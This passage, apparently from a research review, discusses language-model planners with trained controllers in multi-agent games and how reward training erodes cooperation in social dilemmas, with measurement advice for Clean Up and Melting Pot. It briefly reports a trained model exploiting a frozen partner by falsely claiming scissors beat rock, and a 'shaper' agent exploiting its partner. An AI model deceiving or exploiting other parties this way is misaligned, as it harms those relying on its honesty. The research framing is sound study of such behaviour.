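The two teams also differed in both how they made decisions and how they carried them out. The tree's team used rules for both, and it hit with 96 per cent of its shots over all its games. The planner's team hit with 32 per cent. The language model may have made better choices than the tree but lost the advantage through bad aim, or the trained skills may have made up for worse choices in some other way. Letting the tree's rules choose among the four trained skills would have distinguished between these explanations.

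The prompt told the model when to use each skill, and that one player should guard the area while its teammate held the zone. The designers therefore supplied part of the division of labour, as they did in the tree, although Hösch and colleagues say that the system works without manual rule engineering.

Fifteen people also played against all three teams, with 90 games against each. The planner's team won 25.6 per cent of its games, the tree's 13.3 per cent and the single policy's 1.1 per cent. The planner's team had lost narrowly to the tree's, so a ranking from games between programs may not hold for games against people.

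Nine of the 15 people chose the planner's team as the most human-like, five chose the single policy and one chose the tree. The published p-value is 0.027, although a standard chi-square test on these counts gives about 0.04. Either value is evidence only that the votes were unevenly split among the three. If the 14 people who chose one of the top two had picked between them at random, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would occur about 42 per cent of the time. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the planner's team averaged 2.8, just below the neutral score of 3.

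The two teams have conflicting interests, but teammates win or lose together and one planner commands both of them. The study therefore tests control and coordination but not a social dilemma.

### Faults of switching, and how to find them in the logs

Hösch and colleagues suggest three reasons why their planner did not beat the tree. The planner could not tell how far a skill had progressed, it sometimes switched skills too early, and some skills started in states unlike those they were trained on. The study doesn't measure how much each problem lowered performance.

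To find out, a designer needs three times for every subgoal: when the planner observed the game, when its reply arrived and when the subgoal took effect. Pan and colleagues call the time from observation to reply "response latency" and the time from observation to effect "action age". The two differ when a reply has to wait, for instance because the controller is finishing something else. With these times and a record of how each subgoal ended, the main faults look like this:

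| Fault | How it shows in the log | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stale subgoal | The subgoal made sense when the planner observed the game, but was impossible or pointless when it took effect. Failures become more common as action age rises. | Check the subgoal again just before starting it, or plan for a forecast of the state |
| Premature switching | Many subgoals begin and few finish. The agent alternates between two of them and retraces its steps. | Set a minimum time between switches, with exceptions for emergencies |
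| Unfamiliar starting state | The controller usually completes the subgoal, but often fails straight after certain other subgoals. | Begin some training episodes where the other subgoals leave off |

A stale subgoal can look like a bad decision. Giving the planner the later state after the game and having it choose again can help tell the two apart. If it consistently chooses differently, the delay was probably the cause. Researchers can also run the same agent with the game paused during each reply, as Pan and colleagues did. *HIPC* (2026) reduces the problem for a humanoid robot whose planner runs twice a second by shifting the planner's input towards the state expected when the new plan takes over. This is harder with other players, because the forecast has to include their moves.

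Switching subgoals too early can distort a measure of cooperation. Suppose the river in *Clean Up* is twelve moves from the orchard, and the planner makes a new decision every six moves. If it alternates between "clean" and "harvest", the agent walks halfway to the river and back without ever reaching it. A count of subgoals would show that the agent chose to clean half the time, even though it removed no dirt.

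Varied subgoals alone don't show that a planner has this fault. In King of the Hill, the language planner's switches between skills were less predictable than the tree's, with an entropy of 3.19 bits against 2.47. Hösch and colleagues read this as adaptive behaviour, but a planner that kept changing its mind could produce the same figure. Telling the two apart would require checking the log to see whether the skills achieved anything before the planner replaced them.

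Unfamiliar starting states are a particular risk when each skill is trained in its own scene. A "Retreat" skill that always started training in the open may fail when "Combat" leaves the agent in a corner. Two people in the King of the Hill study noticed behaviour that might have had this cause. One saw a player stay at its starting point for a long time, and the other saw players end up on top of trees. Without logs, it is impossible to tell whether the planner or the controller caused this behaviour.

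Some failures occur because the planners don't divide the work well. Tang and colleagues examined 100 failures in Overcooked, where each cook had its own planner and a trained controller. In 96 of them, the planners had given both cooks nearly the same job. A controller had failed to follow its instruction in only three. Slow replies can prolong such clashes, because two planners that choose the same job may not correct the overlap until their next decision. But faster planners could still choose the same job.

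## Deciding whether to train the planner on game reward

If planners keep choosing the same job, training them on the game's reward might teach them to divide the work. The alternative is to freeze the planner, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. Training has little downside in a shared kitchen, but in a social dilemma the planner may also learn that it gets more apples by leaving the cleaning to others.

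### What a frozen planner keeps

Suppose a controller cleans the near bank of the river reliably but usually fails on the far bank. A trained planner would get little reward for choosing the far bank and would choose it less often, while a frozen planner would keep choosing it. The designer can partly correct this by measuring how often the controller completes each subgoal and including those rates in the frozen planner's prompt.

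A planner's rate of cooperation can change even when its weights are frozen. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of language models at three stages: after pretraining, after tuning on example replies, and after further training on preferences or rewards. The tuned models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. In six of the seven families, this drop was larger at both tuned stages than after pretraining alone. A planner with a long game history in its prompt may therefore cooperate less as the game goes on.

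A frozen planner can't adapt its weights to a partner that is learning to exploit it, either. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. Players who both ask for all ten coins get five each and average 27.5 points per round, while players who always give all ten to the winning hand average 50.

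Piche and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, but it was running with low reasoning effort and might have done better with more.

### How reward teaches defection

The textbook Prisoner's Dilemma shows why training on a player's own reward can remove a cooperative prior. Let *q* be the probability that the partner cooperates. Cooperating earns 3 if the partner cooperates and 0 if the partner defects, for an average of 3*q*. Defecting earns 5 or 1 in the same cases, for an average of 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defecting earns 1 + *q* more on average, for any value of *q*.

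Policy-gradient methods adjust a model in the direction that increases its expected reward. Suppose that one adjustable number, θ, determines the probability of cooperating:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is then

−*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + *q*).

This is always negative, so every step lowers θ and makes cooperation less likely.

Let two copies of a model start with a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, which corresponds to a θ of 2.20. The slope is −0.9 × 0.1 × 1.9, or −0.17. With a step size of 1, θ falls to 2.03 and the chance of cooperating to 88 per cent. Each player would have gained 0.03 points from this change if its partner had stayed the same. But both changed, so each loses 0.02. Further steps continue the decline:

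| Training steps | Chance of cooperating | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 1 | 88% | 2.87 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.75 |
| 8 | 49% | 2.24 |
| 12 | 22% | 1.61 |
| 19 | 9% | 1.27 |

In practice, training estimates the slope from sampled games. Suppose the model plays ten games with a partner that always cooperates, and defects in one of them. It earns 3 in nine games and 5 in the other, an average of 3.2. Although cooperating earned 3 every time, that is slightly below the average, so training makes cooperation less likely.

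A stronger cooperative prior delays this but doesn't prevent it. If both players start out cooperating 99.9 per cent of the time, the first step is about 85 times smaller, because a model that hardly ever defects seldom receives the reward for defecting.

The same thing happened when Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own reward. Each model played against itself in three games: Trust-and-Split, a similar game without messages, and a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions renamed A and B. In all three, average rewards ended at the level of greedy play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started above that level and gradually fell to it.

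In Trust-and-Split, the trained models still told each other the truth about their hands, but then asked for all the coins. Training had made them unwilling to share, and a test of a planner's messages alone would not have detected this change.

### When repeated play helps

In a repeated game, defecting can lose more points later than it gains now. Against tit-for-tat, a single defection earns an extra 2 points. In the next round the partner retaliates, and a player that has gone back to cooperating gets 0 instead of 3. With a discount factor of γ, that later loss is worth 3γ, so cooperating scores higher when γ is above two thirds.

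With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step, a punishment of this size deters defection only if it comes within about 40 steps. In *Clean Up*, the other players may take longer than that to notice a free-rider, finish their current subgoals and respond.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) found that a language model trained on its own game reward learned to defect even against tit-for-tat. This would be expected if training credits each move only with the reward from the same round (γ = 0). Some standard software assigns credit this way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had to adapt a common training library because it treated every reply as a separate episode.

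Crediting actions with later rewards isn't enough to produce cooperation if nobody retaliates against defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two copies of a small Gemma model over games of 20 rounds, and both still ended up always defecting. Piche and colleagues got the same result in their Prisoner's Dilemma with a γ of 0.9, well above two thirds. A model that learns alongside a copy of itself loses no later reward by defecting unless the copy already retaliates.

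### Changing the reward

If both players are trained on the sum of their payoffs, cooperating always earns more: a total of 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 2 against a defector. The same policy-gradient step then makes cooperation more likely, but it does so even when the partner defects every time.

In Trust-and-Split, models that Piche and colleagues trained on the players' summed rewards averaged 49.9 points, almost the maximum, when playing copies of themselves. Against models trained only on their own reward, they scored 17.5 and their opponents scored 50.6. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered giving the summed reward to only one of two players. In the stable outcome, that player cooperated and the other defected.

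Tennant and colleagues instead used two rewards based on moral theories. The first, based on duties, penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. The second, a utilitarian reward, was the players' total payoff. Both restored cooperation and partly reversed the selfish behaviour of a model that had first trained on its own payoffs. Some of the learned behaviour carried over to four other simple two-player, two-action games. However, the utilitarian model tended to cooperate whatever its partner did, so a partner could exploit it.

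The duty-based reward would be harder to apply in *Clean Up*, because choosing "harvest" isn't always defection. If enough others are cleaning by agreement, harvesting may be a player's proper share of the work. The designer would have to define when harvesting counts as free-riding, and the planner would learn the designer's definition of fairness.

A more general remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty usually uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to each action. With a penalty weight of *k*, the best policy's odds of cooperating are the original odds multiplied by e^(−Δ/*k*), where Δ is the extra reward for defecting.

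Against a partner that always cooperates, Δ is 2. A model that starts at 90 per cent cooperation, or odds of 9 to 1, would end up as follows:

| Weight of the penalty, *k* | Final chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 77% |

The penalty has the same drawback as the language prior in instructRL, because a large weight also makes it harder for the planner to learn useful lessons, such as avoiding a subgoal that the controller keeps failing to reach. Piche and colleagues set the weight to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.001 in the other two games, so their results don't show whether a strong penalty would have kept the models cooperative.

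### Accounting for the partner's learning

Piche and colleagues got better results by changing the learning rule. Their method, Advantage Alignment, uses each player's "advantage", meaning how much better a move turned out for that player than the average. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + βγA₂S,

where A₂ is the partner's advantage from the current round, S is the discounted sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, and β sets the strength of the extra term.

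Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the previous round went well for the agent, with an advantage of 2, then S is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8, or 1.43, so training reinforces cooperation. If the agent's advantage in the previous round had been −2, the total would be −3.43 and training would discourage cooperation. The agent learns to help its partner only after rounds that went well for the agent.

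These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for versions of Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Training | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy model | Greedy model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Models trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from full cooperation but were much better protected. They were not entirely fair, averaging 44.9 points while the unconditional cooperators averaged 37.1. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat takes less compute and worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

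Piche and colleagues then froze the models they had trained with Advantage Alignment and trained new models against them, using ordinary reinforcement learning on the new models' own reward. The new models learned to cooperate. The same kind of training had produced greedy models in self-play, so the difference came from having a partner that already reciprocated. A designer could include reciprocating partners in a planner's training, although the planner's cooperation would then depend on meeting similar partners later.

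The method isn't yet dependable. In each splitting game, the agent stayed greedy in two of the eight training runs, and when Piche and colleagues tried the method on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs ended in malformed output. Training also requires access to the other player's rewards, though the finished agent doesn't. Each agent was trained and tested in a single two-player game, so the results don't show whether its reciprocity would carry over to a new game, let alone to a seven-player orchard.

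An agent that learns to influence its partner can end up exploiting it. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a "shaper" that updated its weights only after its partner had learned from five games, so it could learn how its play changed the partner's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 points per round and its partner 0.10, although the partner could have got at least 1 by always defecting. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, the shaper led the partner to cooperate, and the partner averaged 2.86.

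A special rule may not be necessary if the training partners are varied enough. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, the broad class that includes language models, against a diverse set of partners. The models learned to adapt to each partner during a game, and ordinary reinforcement learning then led to cooperation. But when Piche and colleagues removed the extra term and still had the model play some games against its older versions, every run became greedy. Those older versions had also been drifting towards greed, so the model may have had little practice with partners that reciprocate.

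### Training a planner on a menu in Overcooked

All these experiments used games without a map. In Mao and Perrault's study, small language models choose subgoals from a menu in Overcooked, which has a map. The study shows what reward training can add to a planner in such a game, but its controllers were scripted. All players in Overcooked also share the same payoff, so a planner had nothing to gain from defecting.

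The two cooks shared one frozen language model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training could change. Each round of training had three stages:

1. The two cooks played six games, choosing subgoals from the menu.
2. The program scored each game by the number of soups delivered, subtracted the average for the six games and divided by their standard deviation.
3. It adjusted each cook's adapter to make that cook's choices in above-average games more likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.

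If the six games ended with 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 deliveries, each game with two would score 1.22. Training would make every choice in those two games more likely for both cooks, including "wait" by a cook who had done nothing useful. This may explain why one cook learned to do nearly all the work in *Asymmetric Advantages* while the other mostly waited.

Training worked with all four language models that Mao and Perrault tried. The trained teams delivered an average of 6.2 to 7.3 soups per game in that kitchen, over five runs with each model. Teams using Qwen3-4B delivered 6.8 soups when the cooks had separate adapters, but only 2.25 when they shared one. In *Clean Up*, sharing an adapter reduced the team's harvest from 93 apples to almost none, because all the players learned the same mixture of jobs.

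Mao and Perrault also tested each trained cook alone. In *Asymmetric Advantages*, one cook delivered four soups and the other delivered two, so neither needed its partner. In *Forced Coordination*, where the kitchen's layout had made the cooks learn to work together, neither delivered any soup alone.

In one *Clean Up* run that Mao and Perrault examined, three players became full-time harvesters, three became full-time cleaners, and the seventh hardly moved. The cleaners ate nothing, but training could still reinforce their choices because every player received the team's total as its reward. Had each player been rewarded only for its own apples, a cleaner would have scored above average in the games where it left to eat, and training would have pushed it towards the orchard. The small models clearly needed training to play well, but in a dilemma the choice of reward would also determine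 whether any of them kept cleaning.

### Training both levels together

When the controller also learns, the designer must decide which level gets which reward, and in what order. Two systems that use language models at both levels take opposite approaches. Both were built for single-agent text games, with tasks such as carrying out simple science experiments.

*Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GLIDER, which first trains the planner and controller to imitate recorded play. Both levels then learn by reinforcement from a fixed set of recordings. The planner receives the game reward earned while a subgoal is active, and the controller receives 1 for completing the subgoal and 0 otherwise. For a new task, GLIDER freezes the controller and continues training only the planner on the game's reward. In a social dilemma, this last stage would expose the planner to the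 same pressure that made other models defect.

*Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) does the reverse. Its planner learns only by imitation, and its controller learns by reinforcement, first from recordings and then through play with a KL penalty. Multi² outscored GLIDER in 14 of 15 comparisons. Park and Kwon also tried the other combinations of training methods on one set of tasks. A planner trained on reward above a controller trained by imitation did worst, and training both levels on reward gave lower and much more variable scores than the Multi² arrangement.

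These results favour leaving the planner out of reward training for the sake of stability. They come from single agents, which have nobody to exploit, so they don't show whether reward training would make a planner exploit others. In a social dilemma, a planner trained by imitation could still learn greedy behaviour from its examples, as could a controller trained the same way.

Training both levels at once in *Clean Up* also risks teaching the planner to avoid cleaning before the controller has learned to do it. Suppose that completing "clean" eventually brings the planner three extra apples, and that each attempt leaves time to harvest one fewer. Cleaning then gains 1.4 apples on average with a controller that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but loses 0.4 with a beginner that succeeds 20 per cent of the time. With the beginner, the planner would stop choosing to clean, and the controller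 would get little of the practice it needs to improve. The result would look like free-riding, even though cleaning would have produced a net gain with a competent controller. This is another reason to train the controller on every subgoal first, and to freeze it before training the planner on game reward.

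## Testing whether cooperation survives in the combined agent

Once the controller is trained and frozen, a researcher can test whether the combined agent keeps its planner's cooperative prior and gains control skill, as the first section claims. In *Clean Up*, where players can gain by defecting, each of the seven players should have its own planner and earn reward only for the apples it collects. The subgoal list, the planner's prompt and the map description should stay the same except for the changes under test.

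### Changing one level at a time

One set of games keeps the trained controllers fixed and changes only the planner:

| Planner | What a comparison with the neutral language model shows |
|---|---|
| Language model with a neutral prompt | – |
| The same model, told to be selfish | Whether the planner's intentions affect what the agent does |
| A small network that learned to choose subgoals from game reward | Whether the agent needs a language model, or only two levels |
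| Random choice of subgoals | How much cooperation comes from the list of subgoals |

Including a selfish planner tests whether the experiment can detect a difference between planners. Huynh and colleagues found that a selfish prompt almost eliminated contributions to a common pool. If agents with selfish planners clean as much as the other agents, the subgoals probably aren't affecting what the controllers do.

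The random planner provides a baseline for the cooperation rate. If two of the four subgoals count as cooperative, random choice produces a rate of 50 per cent, and a language model with the same rate has shown no preference for cooperation. A useful variant picks "clean" as often as the language model does, but at random moments. If the river ends up just as clean, the language model's timing did not help to clean it.

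Unlike the language model, the learned planner has not been trained on text and has been trained on the game's reward. Training a copy of the language model on the same reward would help separate the effects of these two differences.

The other set of games keeps the neutral language model and changes the controller. In the direct-action version, the model names a subgoal and then picks every move itself. In the others, a script or a trained policy makes the moves. Comparing direct action with the script shows what the agent gains by handing over movement, and comparing the script with the trained policy shows what training the controller changes. The second comparison matters most for the cooperative prior, since a script has no reward of its own. The game should pause for every reply from the model, or delays will also affect the direct-action agent's results.

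These make six conditions, because the neutral language model with trained controllers belongs to both sets. A seventh, the selfish planner with a script, is worth adding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with scripts, a team with neutral planners clears 60 cells of the river and a team with selfish planners clears 10, while with trained controllers they clear 30 and 5. The difference between the planners has fallen from 50 cells to 25, so half of it has been lost in the controllers.

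Even a frozen planner may choose differently when the controller changes, because it faces different situations. If a better controller keeps the river clean, the planner has less reason to choose "clean", and its cooperation rate falls although its preferences haven't changed. To test whether the planner itself has changed, the researcher can record a few hundred situations and give every version of the planner the same descriptions. A frozen planner should give the same answers apart from chance. If a planner trained on game reward now picks "harvest" where it used to pick "clean", its prior has changed.

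### What to measure

The outcome for the group comes first. Gallego scored games with a standard set of formulas, in which Rᵢ is the total reward of player *i*, N the number of players and H the number of steps. The collective return is the sum of all the Rᵢ, and efficiency is that sum divided by H. Equality is

E = 1 − Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ),

where the upper sum runs over every ordered pair of players. If all players earn the same, E is 1. If one of seven players earns everything, E is 1/7, or 0.14.

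The equality formula gives odd results when players can lose points. Returns of 10, 10 and −10 produce an equality of −0.33. Leibo and colleagues avoid this in Melting Pot by counting negative returns as zero, which raises the same group's equality to 0.67 but hides the third player's loss. It is safer to also report the worst-off player's return.

High equality can also mean that all the agents did equally badly. Gallego's scripted collector, which never cleaned, scored slightly higher on equality than the best generated program.

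Sustainability is the average time step at which players collect their rewards. In a game of 1,000 steps, a steady harvest gives a value of about 500. Gallego's best *Clean Up* program reached 433. The scripted collector reached only 16 because the apples stopped growing almost at once. A fourth measure, peace, is the average number of players not serving a time-out after being zapped.

None of these measures shows what the planner intended, so the experiment also needs two shares from the log:

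- The share of cooperative subgoals chosen, counting only decisions at which both a cooperative and a selfish subgoal were available.
- The share of chosen subgoals completed, counted separately for cooperative and selfish ones. A player completes "clean" only by removing dirt itself.

The researcher has to decide in advance which subgoals count as cooperative, and in which situations. In *Commons Harvest*, "wait" spares a patch that is down to its last apples but achieves nothing when the patch is full. The log should also record how long each subgoal lasts. An agent that alternates between 10 steps of harvesting and 40 steps of cleaning chooses "clean" for half of its subgoals but spends 80 per cent of its steps on it.

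### Separating intention from skill

Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all attempts that end in a completed cooperative act. These invented figures show how a better controller can make an agent look more cooperative:

| Invented case | Cooperative subgoals chosen, out of 100 | Share completed | Cooperative acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controller | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| Strong controller, same choices | 80 | 60% | 48 |
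| Strong controller, more selfish choices | 60 | 60% | 36 |

Cooperative acts rise from 24 to 48 per cent of attempts between the first two rows, with no change in intention. An observer who saw only the river would conclude that the agent had become twice as cooperative.

In the last row, the planner chooses cooperation less often, but the agent performs more cooperative acts than it did with the weak controller. Multiplying the change in each share by the average of the other separates the planner's effect from the controller's. The fall in cooperative choices contributes −20 × 0.45, or −9 points, and the rise in completion contributes 0.30 × 70, or +21 points. Together they give the observed rise of 12 points. Reporting only this rise would hide the planner's shift away from cooperation.

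A faster controller also makes more attempts per game, so the number of cooperative acts can rise even when both shares stay the same. Researchers should report the number of attempts too.

Better control can also raise the group's return while ruining the resource. Imagine an orchard that holds up to 90 apples and can regrow one every five steps, as long as some are left. Slow controllers collect one apple every ten steps, which the orchard can sustain. Fast controllers collect one every two steps and empty it in 300 steps. The planners choose "harvest" equally often in both cases. These numbers are invented too, and the regrowth rule is simpler than in *Commons Harvest*:

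| | Slow controllers | Fast controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard empty | Never | Step 300 |
| Apples collected after 1,000 steps | 100 | 150 |
| Average step of collection | 500 | 150 |
| Apples collected if the game lasted 2,000 steps | 200 | 150 |

The fast team looks 50 per cent better in a game of normal length if collective return is the only measure. Measuring sustainability as well reveals the collapse, as would running a longer game.

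Mao and Perrault found the opposite mismatch in a real experiment with *Commons Harvest*, where training changed the number of patches that players kept alive much more than it changed the harvest. They describe the harvest as nearly flat, although it rose by 28 per cent, from 77 to 98 apples.

### Playing with strangers and defectors

A team of identical agents can cooperate because every member behaves the same way, so the experiment also needs unfamiliar partners. A Melting Pot scenario combines a familiar game with background players that the agent has never met. Researchers may train their agents in the game by any method and for any length of time, but never with the background players. At test time the agents can no longer learn, and their score is the average reward of the players under test, called the focal players. A language planner can keep notes during an episode, much as a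 trained network uses its memory, but carrying those notes into the next episode would arguably count as learning.

As in the contest that Smith and colleagues describe, the focal players may be residents, who form the majority, or visitors. Agapiou and colleagues describe nine scenarios for *Clean Up*, including these:

| Focal players | Background players | What works well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Four altruists, who keep cleaning whatever the others do | Eating and leaving the river to them |
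| 4 | Three free-riders, who never clean | All cleaning at once, then returning to the orchard |
| 3 | Four turn-takers, who switch between cleaning and eating every 200 steps | Cleaning while the turn-takers eat |
| 6 | One reciprocator, who cleans when at least two others do | Keeping enough players at the river for it to join in |
| 5 | Two suspicious reciprocators, who wait for three others to clean | Three players starting together |

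The score means something different in each scenario. Among altruists, a planner that does its share of the cleaning scores lower than one that only eats. Agapiou and colleagues argue that eating is also best for the group there, because the altruists seldom collect apples themselves. A low score in that scenario therefore doesn't indicate that the planner is selfish.

The free-rider scenario tests whether defectors can exploit a cooperator. A controller that cleans faster makes more apples grow, but the free-riders may eat them all unless it also gets the cleaners back to the orchard quickly. The researcher should therefore run this scenario with both scripted and trained controllers, and record whether the planner keeps choosing "clean" and how much the cleaners and free-riders each earn.

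*Coins*, another Melting Pot game, shows exploitation more plainly. Two players collect coins in two colours, one for each player. Any coin is worth 1 to whoever picks it up, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2. Suppose 50 coins of each colour appear, and the players get equal shares of any colour that both collect:

| Players | First player's return | Second player's return |
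|---|---|---|
| Both take only their own colour | 50 | 50 |
| First takes only its own colour, second takes everything | −25 | 75 |
| Both take everything | 0 | 0 |

In one scenario the background player is either a pure cooperator or a pure defector, and the focal player earns most by taking every coin it can. In four others the background player retaliates after the focal player takes either one of its coins or three within 150 steps, and the focal player earns most by cooperating. An agent with a robust cooperative prior should leave a cooperator's coins alone even when it could take them without punishment, though this will lower its Melting Pot score. The background player's return shows whether the agent left those coins alone.

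Leibo and colleagues found that background players earned more, on average, alongside agents trained on the whole group's reward. But a high return for background players is also not enough to show cooperation, since they can gain either from fair cooperation or from exploiting the focal player. If the focal player earns little and its partner earns a lot, exploitation is the more likely explanation.

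Melting Pot also discourages fixed roles. The 2021 version includes a test in which every player is a copy of the same agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Mao and Perrault's *Clean Up* team had three full-time cleaners, three full-time harvesters and one player that hardly moved. It would fail this test because seven copies of a harvester would leave the river dirty, and seven copies of a cleaner would eat nothing.

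In the ordinary scenarios, the organisers draw each focal player at random from the trained group, and may draw the same agent twice. If they filled all seven places from Mao and Perrault's team this way, they would get fewer than two cleaners about one time in eight. An agent whose planner decides each time who should clean has an advantage under these rules.

A language model may have read the published descriptions of these scenarios, an advantage no reinforcement learner has. Changing the background players' rules, for example by having turn-takers switch every 130 steps, would reduce this advantage.

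### Failures with strangers that come from unfamiliar positions

An agent may do badly with a new partner simply because it has reached a state it never encountered in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a variant of the cat-and-dog game. Alice presses one of several buttons, each controlling two light bulbs. An odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always work out which animal it is. Yet a Bob trained in self-play fails with a new Alice, because he has learned only about the buttons his training partner pressed. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeds with every Alice.

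Gessler and colleagues then tested ten separately trained agents in each of the original Overcooked kitchens. They compared each agent's score in self-play with its score in cross-play, where it cooks with an agent from another training run. They also trained a second group of agents from a wider range of starting positions. They had different agents play together, saved every tenth state, and started more self-play from the saved states. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they couldn't develop a shared convention.

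| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Wider training: self-play | Wider training: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cramped Room* | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| *Asymmetric Advantages* | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| *Coordination Ring* | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| *Forced Coordination* | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| *Counter Circuit* | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play to begin with. In the other three, the wider range of starting positions reduced the gap by 40, 87 and 58 per cent. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from poor coverage of the possible states, and the evidence is strongest in *Forced Coordination*. In *Coordination Ring*, the cross-play score doubled but a gap of 71 points remained.

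These results weaken any claim that a language planner succeeds with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked because it understands them. It may instead succeed because it can choose sensibly from unusual positions. For the experiment in *Clean Up*, the researcher should collect positions from games with many kinds of partner, then test how well the trained controller completes each subgoal from those positions. Without this test, a controller that freezes when an unfamiliar partner blocks its path could make a cooperative planner look like a free-rider.

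OvercookedV2 adds kitchens where good coverage isn't enough. In some, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and has to tell the other by placing ingredients on a counter or pressing a button that deducts points. In the simple version with a button, ordinary agents scored 154 in self-play but −55 in cross-play, because they followed private signals and delivered the wrong soup when paired with strangers. Wider training improved the cross-play score only to −17. The best of four methods, which trains an agent with a varied group of partners, reached 46.

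These kitchens are a better test of what a language model adds, since a planner could infer that the button is the only signal a stranger is sure to understand. All players still share the same reward, so the results would not show whether the planner cooperates when doing so lowers its own reward.

### A hierarchy without a language model

Dividing an agent into two levels can improve its play with new partners even if neither level uses language. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) showed this with HA², an Overcooked agent. Its planner and controller are both neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, with subgoals such as "pick up an onion from the counter".

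The controller trained first. In each short practice episode, it received one subgoal and earned 1 for completing it or −1 for doing something else, with small bonuses for efficient choices such as using a counter that saved steps. Subgoals that had come up less often were more likely to come up next. The planner then trained on the game's usual reward and could choose a new subgoal at every step, but only from those that were possible.

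Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared HA² with two one-level agents. One had trained with a model of human play, and the other, FCP, with a varied group of self-play agents. They trained a version of HA² with each set of partners and gave every agent 48 hours on the same kind of processor. The scores are averages over five kitchens and five training runs:

| Test | Human-model partners: one level | Human-model partners: HA² | Varied partners: one level | Varied partners: HA² |
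|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners | 102.5 | 151.6 | 133.0 | 157.0 |
| Altered kitchens, with a copy of itself | 10.6 | 111.9 | 8.7 | 127.3 |

With new partners, the two-level agents scored 48 and 18 per cent more than the one-level agents. They had trained for fewer steps, about 66 million against 119 million, because running two networks took longer. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues swapped two tiles in the kitchens, the one-level agents nearly stopped delivering soup.

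HA² also outperformed the one-level agents when paired with people, scoring at least 18 per cent more in online studies with 47 and 24 participants. Participants preferred it in 58 per cent of comparisons with the agent trained on the human model and 65 per cent of those with FCP. They also rated it as easier to understand and more cooperative. HA² had no language model, and it shared its reward with the participants.

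Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues attribute the gain to subgoals that people and agents both recognise. Practising many separate subgoals may also have given the controller better coverage of unusual positions, which would fit the findings of Gessler and colleagues. The study doesn't separate these explanations. In both, the benefit comes from the hierarchy and its training, so if a hybrid beats a one-level learner, its language model may not be the reason. The *Clean Up* experiment includes a learned planner to test whether the language model helps.

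Agents can also adapt to a partner's habits without language. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, one of the trained agents that Goel and colleagues compared with language planners. TALENTS sorts recorded play into types of strategy and learns how to respond to each type. During a game, it predicts the partner's next action under every type and gives more weight to the types that predict well. The updating rule allows for a partner who changes strategy partway through. In a version of Overcooked with two recipes and timed orders, TALENTS did better overall than earlier trained agents when paired with unfamiliar agents and with people.

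### How many games and how many controllers

Suppose the researcher wants to tell a cooperation rate of 60 per cent from one of 50 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference, the number of independent episodes needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)²,

which rounds up to 385. Telling 60 from 55 per cent takes about 1,530.

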